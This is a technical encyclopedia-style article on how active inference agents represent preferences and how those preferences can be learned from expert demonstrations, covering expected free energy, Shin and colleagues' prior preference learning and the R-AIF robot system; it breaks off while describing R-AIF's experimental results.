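# Learning the prior preferences of active inference agents from expert demonstrations, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

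## How an active inference agent represents what it wants

Active inference is a framework for modelling how an agent perceives, plans and acts. It grew out of the free energy principle, which Karl Friston developed in neuroscience as an account of the brain, and researchers now also use it in psychology, machine learning and robotics. The agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, and it perceives and chooses actions by reducing some form of a quantity called free energy. It needs no reward signal. Its wants are represented by a probability distribution over the things it might observe, called the prior preference, which gives higher probability to observations the agent wants more. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a synthesis of the discrete-time theory, describes a preference as something the agent believes it is likely to work towards.

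Designers usually write the prior preference distribution by hand. In a small literature, researchers instead learn it from recordings of an expert, which brings active inference close to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In both cases, the preferences enter the agent's decisions through the same formula, the expected free energy.

### The world and the agent's model of it

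The usual setting is a partially observed Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and the agent receives an observation o′ with probability P(o′|s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot in a corridor, the state might be its position, and the observation might be a camera image that looks much the same from several positions.

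The agent's generative model consists of its own version of these two distributions and a belief about the initial state. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, distinguish this model from the "generative process", the real environment that produces the data. The two can differ, and an agent with a sensible preference but a wrong model will still act badly.

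Perception consists of updating a belief Q(s), a probability for each possible hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the exact update: predict the next state from the last belief and action, then reweight each state by how well it explains the new observation. For large problems this is intractable, so the agent looks for the Q that minimises the variational free energy:

F(Q) = E_Q[log Q(s) − log P(o, s)]

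Here E_Q is an average over states drawn from Q, and P(o, s) is the probability of the state before the observation times the probability of the observation in that state. Minimising F amounts to inference because F equals KL(Q(s)‖P(s|o)) − log P(o). The first term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log Q − log P], which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. The second term, the "surprise" of the observation, does not depend on Q, so changing Q to lower F brings Q closer to the exact Bayesian answer, P(s|o).

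### Expected free energy

Future observations have not arrived yet, so a planning agent has to average over the ones it predicts. The score it minimises is the expected free energy (EFE), which Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, writes in its most common form as

EFE(a) = − E_Q(o|a)[log P̃(o)] − E_Q(o|a)[KL(Q(s|o, a) ‖ Q(s|a))]

In this formula, a is the action, or sequence of actions, under evaluation. Q(s|a) and Q(o|a) are the agent's predictions of the states and observations, respectively, that would follow. Q(s|o, a) is the belief the agent would hold about the states after seeing o. P̃(o) is the prior preference.

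The first average, E[log P̃(o)], is the pragmatic value, which is high when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second is the epistemic value, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to shift its beliefs. Both have a minus sign because the agent minimises EFE, so it favours actions that bring preferred observations and actions that teach it something.

The same quantity has a second reading. Epistemic value equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the average entropy of observations within each state, where the entropy H = −Σ p log p measures how spread out a distribution is. Substituting this into the formula and collecting terms gives

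EFE(a) = KL(Q(o|a) ‖ P̃(o)) + E_Q(s|a)[H(P(o|s))]

The first term, risk, is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is high when the agent expects to end up in states whose observations are noisy. The risk term makes clear, as the pragmatic reading does not, that the agent tries to match a distribution of outcomes rather than simply seek the most preferred one. If ambiguity is zero, an agent with an 80/20 preference for green over red does best by seeing green 80 per cent of the time, and does slightly worse if it is certain to see green.

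A small case makes the arithmetic concrete. A machine is either working or broken, with equal probability, and has a lamp that shows green or red. The agent prefers green: P̃(green) = 0.8 and P̃(red) = 0.2. A test button turns the lamp green with probability 0.9 if the machine works and 0.1 if it is broken. A demo button turns it green with probability 0.7 whatever the machine's condition. With natural logarithms:

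| | Test button | Demo button |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of green | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.916 | −0.639 |
| Epistemic value | 0.368 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.028 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0.611 |
| Expected free energy | 0.548 | 0.639 |

The last row can be calculated from either pair of rows, as minus pragmatic value minus epistemic value or as risk plus ambiguity. The agent presses the test button because the test tells it about the machine, even though the demo button would show it green more often. An observer who assumed that the agent was only pursuing its preferred colour would wrongly conclude that it likes red. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour can make the same mistake.

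The formula has two common variants. Some authors define the preference over hidden states instead of observations, so risk compares predicted states with preferred ones. Others add a term for agents that do not yet know their own model's parameters. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) expresses EFE as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, where novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about the parameters.

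### Preferences as rewards

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative framework, describes goals with a reward, a number that scores a single step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows a particular policy. In active inference, however, "policy" traditionally means a fixed sequence of actions, as Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. Nuijten and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the sequence a plan.

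A preference converts into a reward and back through an exponential:

P̃(o) ∝ exp R(o), so that R(o) = log P̃(o) + constant

Pragmatic value then equals expected reward, up to a constant. In the lamp example, the 4 to 1 preference for green means that its reward is higher by log 4, about 1.39. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, since they must sum to one.

Multiplying the rewards, however, can change the agent's choice. Doubling them turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, which raises the EFE of the test button to 1.08 but that of the demo button to only 0.89, so the agent now presses the demo button. An agent that only maximised reward would choose the same button before and after. Wei makes this dependence explicit with a scale λ, setting P̃(o) ∝ exp(λR(o)), so that the agent in effect maximises reward plus 1/λ times information gain. The sharpness of the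 preferences therefore determines both how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another and how much reward it will give up to gain information.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite sharpness, any action sequence that minimises EFE also maximises expected reward, and that among equally rewarding sequences the agent picks the one that keeps its future states most varied. However, the standard scheme, which scores whole action sequences and adds up their weights, guarantees reward-optimal actions only when the agent plans one step ahead. Guaranteeing them over longer horizons requires a recursive version, "sophisticated inference", in which the agent assumes that it will also choose well at each later step.

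Reinforcement learning can handle partial observability without a separate epistemic term. An agent that plans over its own beliefs, and anticipates updating them, gathers information exactly when doing so increases its expected reward. Wei argues that EFE approximates this Bayes-optimal behaviour. An agent that commits to a fixed plan ignores the benefit of what it will learn along the way, and the epistemic term adds some of that benefit back as a bonus. Wei's theorem bounds the shortfall from the optimum, and the bound is tighter with the bonus than without it, though a tighter bound does not prove better performance. The theorem also assumes an information gain of at least 2 at every step, which is impossible with fewer than eight possible observations, so it does not cover the lamp. It further assumes that the agent's preference is strong enough to keep it from collecting information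 for its own sake.

Experiments support the epistemic term more directly. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) compared full EFE planning with versions without some of its terms, in three grid worlds where sensing had value. The full version did better than a planner that used only expected reward.

What remains is to turn scores into actions. The standard rule is a softmax, which gives each plan a probability that falls exponentially with its expected free energy:

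Q(a) ∝ exp(−ζ · EFE(a))

The number ζ is the precision. At high precision the agent almost always takes the best plan, and at very low precision it acts nearly at random, according to *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of deep-learning implementations by Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022). With the original lamp preference, the test button has a probability of 52 per cent at a precision of 1 and 71 per cent at a precision of 10. Because the softmax assigns a probability to every recorded action, one can also learn from an expert's choices by searching for the preference that makes the recording most likely. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same exponential form.

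### Why hand-written preferences go wrong

A thermostat's preference is easy to write as a probability distribution concentrated near 20 degrees. In a task with several stages, though, the obvious preference can favor the wrong actions. The standard example is the mountain car, a simulated car in a valley. Its engine is too weak to climb straight to the goal on the hillside, so it has to back up the opposite slope first and use the momentum.

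A designer who knows only the goal would probably choose a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on the goal position g. Its logarithm is −(x − g)²/2σ² plus a constant, where x is the car's position and σ the width of the curve, so pragmatic value drops with the square of the distance from g. Each metre the car backs away from the goal for its necessary run-up therefore lowers pragmatic value by more than the metre before. Only an agent that plans far enough ahead to foresee reaching the top will make the run-up.

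Noel, van Hoof and Millidge (2021), in *Online reinforcement learning with sparse rewards through an active inference capsule*, measured how far ahead an agent needs to plan. Their agents minimised the free energy of the expected future, which is closely related to EFE. The fastest possible run takes about 70 simulation steps. Agents with the goal-centred Gaussian reached the goal within the 200-step limit when they planned 90 steps ahead, but failed when they planned 60 ahead because they began by swinging forwards. The Gaussian can therefore work, but the planner has to find the route without any guidance from it.

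Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, use the same car to argue against using one fixed distribution for all situations, which they call a global preference. They propose a local preference, p̃(o′|o), which defines what the agent should want to see next given what it sees now. At the bottom of the valley, a local preference can favour moving away from the goal.

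A designer can also keep the distribution simple and let it change with time. Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of the preference affects an agent's performance and learning, a question they describe as neglected. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see their position but had to learn what their actions do. The preference varied in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a soft one spreads it over the tiles according to their distance from the target. A goal-shaped preference has a different target tile for each time step, so that the targets trace a path, while an unshaped one has the final goal as its target at every step. Ten agents with each of the four combinations ran for 200 episodes. In each episode, they evaluated 256 possible four-move plans, six of which lead to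 the goal.

Shaping made the largest difference. All ten agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. Those with soft, shaped preferences learned more slowly and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent of agents succeeding in most later episodes. Among the unshaped agents, those with soft preferences reached the goal 15 per cent of the time and those with hard preferences 14.2 per cent, a difference too small to support a conclusion with ten agents in each group.

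The shaped agents succeeded, but they found one route and stayed on it, so they learned little about the rest of the grid. The unshaped agents eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could help them cope if something blocked a path, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

The unshaped agents' failure after they had found the goal is more surprising. They came to rate some useless plans above successful ones because of the risk term. A sharply peaked preference is closer, in KL divergence, to a vague prediction than to a confident prediction of some other tile. As an invented example, suppose the preference puts 0.92 on the goal tile and 0.01 on each of the other eight. A familiar plan that succeeds passes through three ordinary tiles, at a risk of 4.61 each, before it reaches the goal at a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. A plan the agent has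 hardly tried, so that its predictions spread evenly over all nine tiles, has a risk of 1.91 per move and 7.6 in total, so it rates better on risk than the successful plan. If each step had its own preference, with 0.92 on the right tile for that step, the successful plan's total risk would be only 0.33 and the problem would disappear.

Two things limited the damage in the experiment. The variational free energy penalised the unfamiliar plans, and the agents chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, so one overrated plan seldom determined the choice. The mistaken rating was also useful because it led agents to try what they did not know.

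Torresan and colleagues compare specifying a preference to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Soft preferences correspond to dense rewards, hard preferences to sparse rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping. Specifying preferences is therefore hard for the same reasons as designing rewards. In their grid, the best preference required the designer to already know a good path, which is easy with nine tiles but unrealistic in most tasks worth automating.

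The strength of a preference is as hard to set as its location. In simulations of agents that had to satisfy bodily needs to survive, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) reports that giving extra weight to one need helped where the unmodified agent was struggling but reduced survival where it was already coping. No one setting was right for both situations. The paper's explanation is that reweighting overcommits the agent to a single need. Mazzaglia and colleagues list how to define preferences as an unresolved problem for many practical applications.

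### What an expert could supply

Recordings of an expert are one of several alternatives to having the designer guess the preferences. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) let an agent build preferences from its own experience, with no reward and no teacher. The agent counts the states or outcomes it meets and comes to prefer the frequent ones. Noel and colleagues learned preferences from the environment's reward, by training a network to score each observation by the reward that tends to follow it. The first method produces whatever habits the agent happens to fall into, and the second requires a reward that somebody has already written. Learning from demonstrations avoids both problems but requires someone who can do the task.

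Expert demonstrations can also teach an agent more than preferences. The expert's observations show what the expert seeks, so the agent can learn a preference over observations without a record of the expert's actions. If the recordings do include actions, they also show how the world responds, and so can train the agent's generative model. Mazzaglia and colleagues point out that this is especially useful where letting the agent collect its own experience would be expensive or unsafe. The agent can also learn the expert's policy directly. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's actions from the expert's observations, but does not identify the purpose of the behaviour it copies.

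The most ambitious option is to infer several of these at once. A driver may brake early because of a preference (they dislike being close to the car in front) or because of their model of the road (they expect that car to stop). The braking alone fits both explanations.

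## Learning a preference by predicting the expert's next observation

One way to learn a preference from an expert is to assume that the expert wanted whatever happened next. Shin and colleagues named this approach prior preference learning from experts. They trained a neural network to predict the expert's next observation from the current one. A new agent then used that prediction as its prior preference, so it did better the more closely its observations matched what the expert would have seen. The first preprint appeared in January 2021, and *Neurocomputing* published the paper in July 2022.

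Active inference agents traditionally compare whole sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With three possible actions, there are 59,049 plans of 10 steps and about 10⁴³ plans of 90 steps. Reinforcement learning avoids this enumeration by learning a long-run value for each situation, built up from one-step rewards. The method depends on a result from Shin and colleagues, who showed that expected free energy (EFE) can be broken up in the same way, so that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can minimise it.

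### Expected free energy as a negative value

The derivation starts by replacing the fixed plan with a stochastic policy, φ(a|s). The agent's fifth action, for example, now depends on the state it has reached by then instead of being fixed at the outset.

The difference can be large. In an invented example, an agent's first move takes it to one of two rooms with equal probability, and a different button opens the exit in each. The agent's preference gives probability 0.9 to seeing the exit open and 0.1 to seeing it shut. A fixed plan must specify the button in advance, so it works half the time and its pragmatic value is ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.1, or −1.20. A policy that picks the button after seeing the room always works, so its pragmatic value is log 0.9, or −0.11. The same gap appears wherever an agent can react to what happens.

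The next step separates the cost of one move from the cost of everything after it. Write g(s, a) for the EFE of a single step, which is minus the pragmatic value and minus the epistemic value of the observation that follows action a in state s. The EFE of following the policy from state s onwards is the sum of these one-step costs, averaged over the actions and states that the agent expects. Splitting off the first term of the sum leaves a quantity of the same kind, one step later:

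G_φ(s) = E[g(s, a) + G_φ(s′)]

where φ supplies the action a and the agent's model supplies the next state s′.

This has the form of the Bellman equation from reinforcement learning, in which the value of a state is the expected sum of the next step's reward and the next state's value, V_φ(s) = E[r + V_φ(s′)]. Setting r = −g and V = −G turns one equation into the other. Expected free energy is therefore a negative value function, and an agent that minimises it maximises the expected sum of the rewards −g.

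To improve the policy, the agent needs to compare actions. Shin and colleagues do this by changing only the first step: some other distribution q(a) chooses the current action, and φ chooses all the later ones. The resulting "one-step substituted" EFE is lowest when q favours the actions with the lowest G_φ(s, a), the cost of taking a now and following φ afterwards. If the agent makes the best choice now and assumes that it will do so at every later step too, the recursion becomes

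G(s, a) = g(s, a) + E[min over a′ of G(s′, a′)]

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, solves this same equation apart from the sign, without the agent having to list its possible plans. It keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the new state. In practice, it multiplies later values by a discount factor γ, slightly below one, so that distant rewards count for less.

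The recursion, which is close in structure to sophisticated inference, is simplest when the agent can see the state. If the state is hidden, the agent's belief about it must replace s throughout, because the epistemic value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. Epistemic value also changes as the agent's model improves, whereas textbook Q-learning assumes a fixed reward for a given move.

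### The reward for a single step

After each move, the agent receives

r = log p̃(o′|o) + epistemic term

The first part is the log-probability, under the learned preference, of the observation o′ that follows o. The epistemic term measures how far o′ shifts the agent's belief about the new state from what it had predicted. This one number contains everything specific to active inference, so the rest of the agent can be an ordinary reinforcement learner.

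In both the first and last versions of the preprint, the pseudocode mistakenly omits the minus sign that the reward equation has in the text. An agent that maximised the quantity as printed would seek out whatever the expert's data made least likely, so a reimplementation needs the sign from the derivation.

A continuous density is also awkward as a reward because its size depends on the units. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 and so lowers every reward by log 100, about 4.6. This makes no difference if all episodes have the same length. But if their length can vary, the level of the rewards affects behaviour, and the expert's data do not determine the right level. Raising every reward gives the agent a reason to survive in a task that ends when it fails, but a reason to delay in a task that ends at the goal.

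### Fitting the preference

The training data are pairs of successive observations (o, o′) from the expert's recordings. The network takes in o and outputs a probability distribution over o′, and training adjusts its parameters θ to maximise the total log-probability of what actually followed:

maximise over θ: Σ log p̃_θ(o′|o)

This is ordinary supervised learning. It needs no simulator, reward or record of the expert's actions, so in principle a video of someone doing the task would be enough. After the network has fitted the data, its parameters stay fixed and Q-learning begins. The new agent acts in the environment, scores each transition with the network, and gradually learns which actions produce transitions like the expert's.

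The agent still has to discover those actions for itself. The preference specifies that the car should now be a little further to the left, and the agent learns by trial and error which pedal moves it there.

Using an expert also specifies which outcomes the agent should learn to prefer. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and Friston (2019) let agents form preferences from their own experience on a frozen lake where a frisbee lies among holes in the ice. The agents started with no preferences and could learn to seek either the frisbee or the holes. A designer who wants the agent to retrieve the frisbee has to supply some information about which outcome is good, and recordings of a competent player provide it.

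### Local against global preferences

The learned distribution is a local preference. The mountain car problem illustrates how this differs from a global preference, because the car has to reverse up the left-hand slope before it can climb to the goal on the right.

Suppose the car is at position −0.500 and rolling left at 0.020 per step, and that a push changes its speed by 0.001. An expert at this point would push left to gain height. Take as the global preference a bell curve centred on the goal at 0.5, with a width of 0.5. Take as the local preference a bell curve centred on the expert's next position, with a width of 0.001. Ignoring gravity, and leaving out the constant in each log-probability, the rewards are:

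| Push | Next position | Reward under global preference | Reward under local preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.521 | −2.085 | 0 |
| None | −0.520 | −2.081 | −0.5 |
| Right | −0.519 | −2.077 | −2.0 |

The widths are made up for illustration. The global preference slightly favours the wrong push, while the local preference strongly favours the correct one, so even an agent that considers only the next step would back up the slope.

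The local preference can do this because the expert has already planned ahead. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the preference mixes a step's immediate reward with its long-run advantages. Backing away from the goal scores well because it helps reach the goal later, even though being at the bottom of the left-hand slope isn't desirable in itself.

The goal-shaped preferences that Torresan and colleagues later tested solve the same problem, but their targets are set by time step. An agent that falls behind after a bad move is therefore compared with where it should have been by then. A local preference depends on where the agent is, so it can guide the agent from there if the expert's recordings include a similar situation.

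The network has no data far from the expert's path, so the probabilities it gives there are unreliable. Behaviour cloning has the same weakness, and small errors can carry a cloned policy into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Q-learning offers some protection because it takes later rewards into account. If the network gives low probabilities to unfamiliar transitions, the agent will learn to steer back to familiar ones. But the agent may learn to go to a region the expert never visited if the network gives transitions there too high a probability.

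### The experiments

Besides MountainCar, Shin and colleagues tested the method on two other classic control problems, CartPole and Acrobot. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Acrobot, the agent uses a motor at the middle joint of a hanging two-part arm to swing the arm's tip above a given height. An observation consists of two numbers in MountainCar, four in CartPole and six in Acrobot. The preference network learned from 5,000 pairs of observations for each task, and the reported learning curves are averages over 50 runs.

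The experiments varied three things. One was the preference, which was either the learned local one or a global one. Another was whether batches of the expert's own transitions were mixed into the data for Q-learning. The last was whether the reward included the epistemic term. (The paper's text and its table number these combinations differently, again in both the first and last preprints, so a setting's number is not enough to identify it.)

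The paper concludes that the local preference was more effective than the global one. This supports its case against a single fixed distribution, but the two agents started with different information. The global preference contains only the location of the goal, while the local one contains 5,000 examples of how to get there, so its advantage is unsurprising.

The runs without expert batches are a cleaner test of the learned preference, because the agent learns about the expert only through the frozen network. With expert batches, it also learns directly from the expert's transitions. Q-learning assigns values to actions, so it can use those transitions only if the recording includes the expert's actions, and the method then loses the advantage of needing only observations.

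The epistemic term made little difference. All three simulators are deterministic and the agent observes their full state, so it learns little from an observation once it can predict the effects of its actions. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about tasks like the lamp and the broken machine, where an agent has to act to find something out.

Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two others that learn from demonstrations, behaviour cloning and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning needs the expert's actions, which the preference network does not, but it does not need to interact with the environment. That comparison is therefore between methods that use different resources as well as different algorithms. The version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning they tested divides the continuous observations into a grid of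 cells.

The grid puts maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. Dividing each number in the observation into ten intervals gives 100 cells for MountainCar, 10,000 for CartPole and a million for Acrobot. Five thousand pairs contain at most 10,000 different observations, so they would leave at least 99 per cent of Acrobot's cells empty. Versions that represent the reward with a neural network do not need a grid, and would have been a fairer comparison for a method that also uses a neural network. The win over the discretised version mainly shows that networks generalise better than tables.

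Another experiment used the learned rewards in three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. A2C and PPO adjust a policy directly, using an estimate of how much better than average each action was, and PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The theory implies that any of them can use the reward, since a frozen preference network returns a number for each step.

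The paper claims only that its results show the "possibility" of active inference with rewards based on EFE, and of applying it to inverse reinforcement learning. Three small simulators with a handful of discrete actions could hardly support a stronger claim, and they leave open whether the method would work with camera images, continuous movements or hidden states.

### The claim about ill-posedness

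Shin and colleagues say that their method avoids a problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which is ill-posed because the data do not single out one reward. Many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

EFE fixes the form of the reward in advance, so the only unknown is the density p̃(o′|o). Estimating it is a well-posed problem. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, a single distribution fits best wherever the expert has been. Unlike in inverse reinforcement learning, zero reward everywhere is not a candidate, because it would correspond to a flat distribution that predicts the expert badly. But a good fit does not show that the distribution is also what the expert *prefers*.

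Prior preference learning has a practical advantage over classical inverse reinforcement learning because it fits one network and then trains one agent. The classical method proposes a reward, works out how an agent would behave under it, compares that behaviour with the expert's, and repeats this cycle many times.

### Who has built on it

The university repository lists four Web of Science citations and six Scopus citations for the journal version of the paper by Shin and colleagues. Torresan and colleagues cite the paper as one of two exceptions to the rule that designers have to specify an active inference agent's preferences in advance.

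The most direct successor, *A Neural Active Inference Model of Perceptual-Motor Learning* (Yang, Diaz and colleagues, 2022), kept the theory but used no expert. It modelled how people intercept a moving target. In the original human experiment, volunteers used a foot pedal to control their speed along a straight path and tried to meet a ball that changed speed, usually by accelerating. The simulated agent chose among six pedal positions and learned the EFE of each with the Q-learning scheme of Shin and colleagues.

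The agent's preference was written by hand. A formula used the positions and speeds of the agent and the target to calculate the difference between the agent's speed and the speed it would need to intercept the target if the target kept its current speed. The preference was highest when this difference was zero. Since the formula ignores the target's coming change of speed, an agent that followed it from moment to moment would tend to arrive late.

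Yang and colleagues found that the discount factor determined whether this happened. With γ = 0, the agent considered only the next step and matched the target's current motion. With γ = 0.99, it sped up before the target accelerated, much as the human volunteers had done. The long-run value made up for a short-sighted preference, whereas in the mountain car a far-sighted preference makes up for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

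The active inference agents intercepted the target in about 90 per cent of trials, against 22 per cent for a DQN agent and 47 per cent for the volunteers. Neither comparison is strong evidence about active inference itself. The DQN agent received a reward only at the end of each trial, while the active inference agents had the designers' formula to guide them at every step. The volunteers had to judge distances and speeds by eye, and practised far less than the agents, which trained for 3,000 episodes per run. A more informative comparison is between the full agent and one without the epistemic term, which did nearly as well, although its results varied more from run to run. Yang and colleagues suggest that the term steadies learning by encouraging the agent to explore. Their version of it is the agent's error in predicting the next observation, which is a cruder quantity than information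 gain.

Neither study had to deal with observations that leave out something important. MountainCar's observations include the car's velocity as well as its position. If they included only the position, the expert crossing the valley floor to the left would look identical to the expert crossing it to the right. A network that predicted a single bell curve would centre it between the two possible next positions, so the learned preference would favour a car that hardly moved. A preference learned from single camera images has the same problem, because one image does not show which way things are moving.

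A robot that works from images therefore needs a preference that depends on what it saw before. In *R-AIF*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a memory to learn such a preference. Like Shin and colleagues' network, it learns from a small set of demonstrations and ignores the actions, but it predicts the next preferred hidden state instead of the next observation.

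## Learning preferred latent states for robots from a few successful episodes

R-AIF (robust active inference) learns from camera images. Preferences are hard to define directly over images, because a moving shadow can change thousands of pixels without mattering to the task, while a gripper that narrowly misses its target changes very few. Nguyen and colleagues therefore define the preference over latent states, which are compact summaries that a neural network computes from the images. The agent has to learn these summaries while also learning which of them to prefer.

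A second system, from 2026, builds on the same idea and uses only five expert episodes. Both systems also receive the environment's reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour alone. The demonstrations mostly help the agent find a reward it would rarely reach by chance.

### A world model with a memory

Both systems use a recurrent state-space model, a neural-network version of the agent's generative model. "Recurrent" means that the model has a memory h_t, a list of numbers it updates at every step from the previous latent state and action. It uses this memory to predict the next latent state, p(s_t|h_t), before the new image arrives. An encoder then uses the new image o_t to revise the prediction to q(s_t|o_t, h_t), and decoders reconstruct the image and predict the reward from the revised state.

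Apart from the reward prediction, training lowers

KL(q(s_t|o_t, h_t) ‖ p(s_t|h_t)) − E_q[log p(o_t|s_t, h_t)]

The first term is small when the model predicted the state well without the image, and the second is small when the state contains enough information to rebuild the image. Their sum is the variational free energy in a different form.

In the pixel version of mountain car, the agent sees only a 64 × 64 picture, so it has to get the car's speed and direction from its memory. Noel and colleagues had already used this kind of memory in an active inference agent.

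After training, the model can also run without images. Given the current state and a series of possible actions, it predicts the states and rewards that would follow. Researchers call these predictions imagined trajectories. An agent can practise on them instead of on a real robot, where attempts are slow and can break things.

### Learning which states to prefer

R-AIF's preference model is a second recurrent state-space model with the actions left out. While the world model predicts the state that will follow a particular movement, the preference model predicts the next state in successful episodes, p_φ(s_t|s_{t−1}). If the gripper is to the left of a button, the preference model should predict a state in which the gripper is slightly closer to it. The world model's decoder can turn the predicted state into an image, so a researcher can see what the agent is aiming for at any moment.

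R-AIF keeps training its preference model on the agent's own attempts, whereas Shin and colleagues fitted theirs once, to an expert's recordings. To separate good steps from bad ones, R-AIF gives every step a rating ρ between −1 and 1 after each episode. A step at which the robot achieves the goal gets 1, and the rating shrinks by a constant factor for each step further back. If that factor were 0.9, the step ten moves before a success would get 0.35. Ratings below a small threshold become zero, so steps long before the success do not count. If the episode fails, the last step gets −1, and earlier steps get ratings progressively closer to zero. In successful expert episodes, every step after the first gets 1.

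The rating controls the preference model's training loss:

[ρ_t > 0] · KL(q_φ(s_t|o_t) ‖ p_φ(s_t|s_{t−1})) − ρ_t · sim(ŝ_t, s_t)

The bracket equals 1 when the rating is positive and 0 otherwise, so the model learns to predict the next state only from steps that led to success. In the second part, ŝ_t is the preference model's encoding of the current image and s_t is the world model's. The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training makes the two encodings more similar on steps that led to success and less similar on steps that led to failure, which is why Nguyen and colleagues call the method contrastive. A failed episode therefore changes how the preference model encodes a bad situation, but does not directly teach it which next state to avoid.

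The published pseudocode limits the final ratings to between 0 and 1, but the text gives the range as −1 to 1, so the pseudocode probably contains a misprint. An implementation that followed it would lose the negative ratings, which push the agent away from failure, and would learn only from successes.

R-AIF stores its experience in two collections, one with all episodes and one with only the successful ones, and trains equally on both. The collection of successes starts with the expert's episodes. The agent's own successes are added as it practices and can eventually far outnumber the expert's. On one robot task, the agent practices for three million steps, or about 6,000 episodes, compared with six episodes from the expert.

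The preference therefore drifts from what the expert did towards what the agent does when it succeeds. This is useful if the expert was clumsy, but the learned preference is then not a record of what the expert wanted. Suppose the expert steered carefully around a vase, and the agent later succeeds by knocking it over. Knocking over the vase becomes part of the preferred trajectory, because only the success signal separates good episodes from bad ones.

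### Turning preferred states into actions

A policy network chooses R-AIF's actions, and a value network estimates the long-run score from each state. Both learn from imagined trajectories. Starting from a state the agent has really been in, the world model predicts where the current policy would lead, and the preference model predicts a series of preferred states. Nguyen and colleagues give each imagined step the score

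r + sim(s, ŝ) − IG

where r is the predicted reward, s the imagined state, ŝ the preferred state for that step, and IG an estimate of information gain. The value network learns the discounted sum of these scores.

The first two terms replace log P̃(o), the log-probability of an observation under the prior preference. Nguyen and colleagues justify this by arguing that similar states lead to similar observations. The resulting preference is fairly weak. Each latent state is a list of variables with a few possible values each, and the cosine similarity of two states is the share of variables on which they agree, so it runs from 0 to 1. Used as a log-probability, it makes a perfect match only e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as a state with nothing in common. The formula fixes that limit in advance, whereas Shin and colleagues' network could learn from the data how tightly to constrain the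 next observation.

A perfect match also raises the reward by 1, exactly as much as being at the goal does. This is harmless in mountain car, where the reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal and the episode ends. Similarity can at most cancel the −1 for a step, so the agent gains nothing by following the preferred path without finishing.

In standard active inference, information gain counts in an action's favour, but R-AIF's third term counts information about the model's parameters against it. R-AIF trains several small networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions differ more where they have had less training data, so the disagreement estimates how much the agent would learn by going there. R-AIF subtracts this estimate from the score, which steers the agent away from these places.

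Nguyen and colleagues describe this penalty as intended, saying that the agent takes more certain actions to maintain "homeostasis". However, their appendix derives the term from the standard formula and changes its sign in the process. One line contains E[log Q(s) − log Q(s|θ)], where θ stands for the model's parameters. This equals minus the information gain, but the derivation ends with plus the information gain. Expected free energy therefore does not justify the penalty. There might be a practical justification, since a policy trained on imagined trajectories can learn to exploit the world model's mistakes, and avoiding disagreement keeps the policy where the model is more reliable. Demonstrations also reduce the need to explore.

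R-AIF encourages some exploration through a bonus for varied actions and another for states that its world model predicts with high uncertainty. The standard epistemic value of an observation is the uncertainty about the state before the observation minus the uncertainty that remains after it. R-AIF uses only the first term because it imagines latent states but no observations. This uncertainty bonus therefore also rewards randomness that no observation could resolve. Its coefficient is 0.0003, while the penalty on disagreement is not scaled down.

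The preference model ignores actions, so video of an expert would be enough to train it, but the rest of R-AIF needs recorded actions. The world model learns from them, including the expert's, and the policy's objective contains an "actor refresh" term that Nguyen and colleagues found useful for good performance. This term appears to reward the policy for reproducing recorded actions, much as behaviour cloning does.

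### Results on mountain car and robot arms

Nguyen and colleagues tested R-AIF on 16 tasks: mountain car, 13 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, and two tasks from robosuite, a robot simulator. The robot tasks combined images from three or four camera angles, and the reward changed only when the robot achieved the goal. The experts were reinforcement learning agents trained with direct access to the simulator's state. They supplied about 22 episodes for mountain car, 6 for Meta-World and 40 for robosuite.

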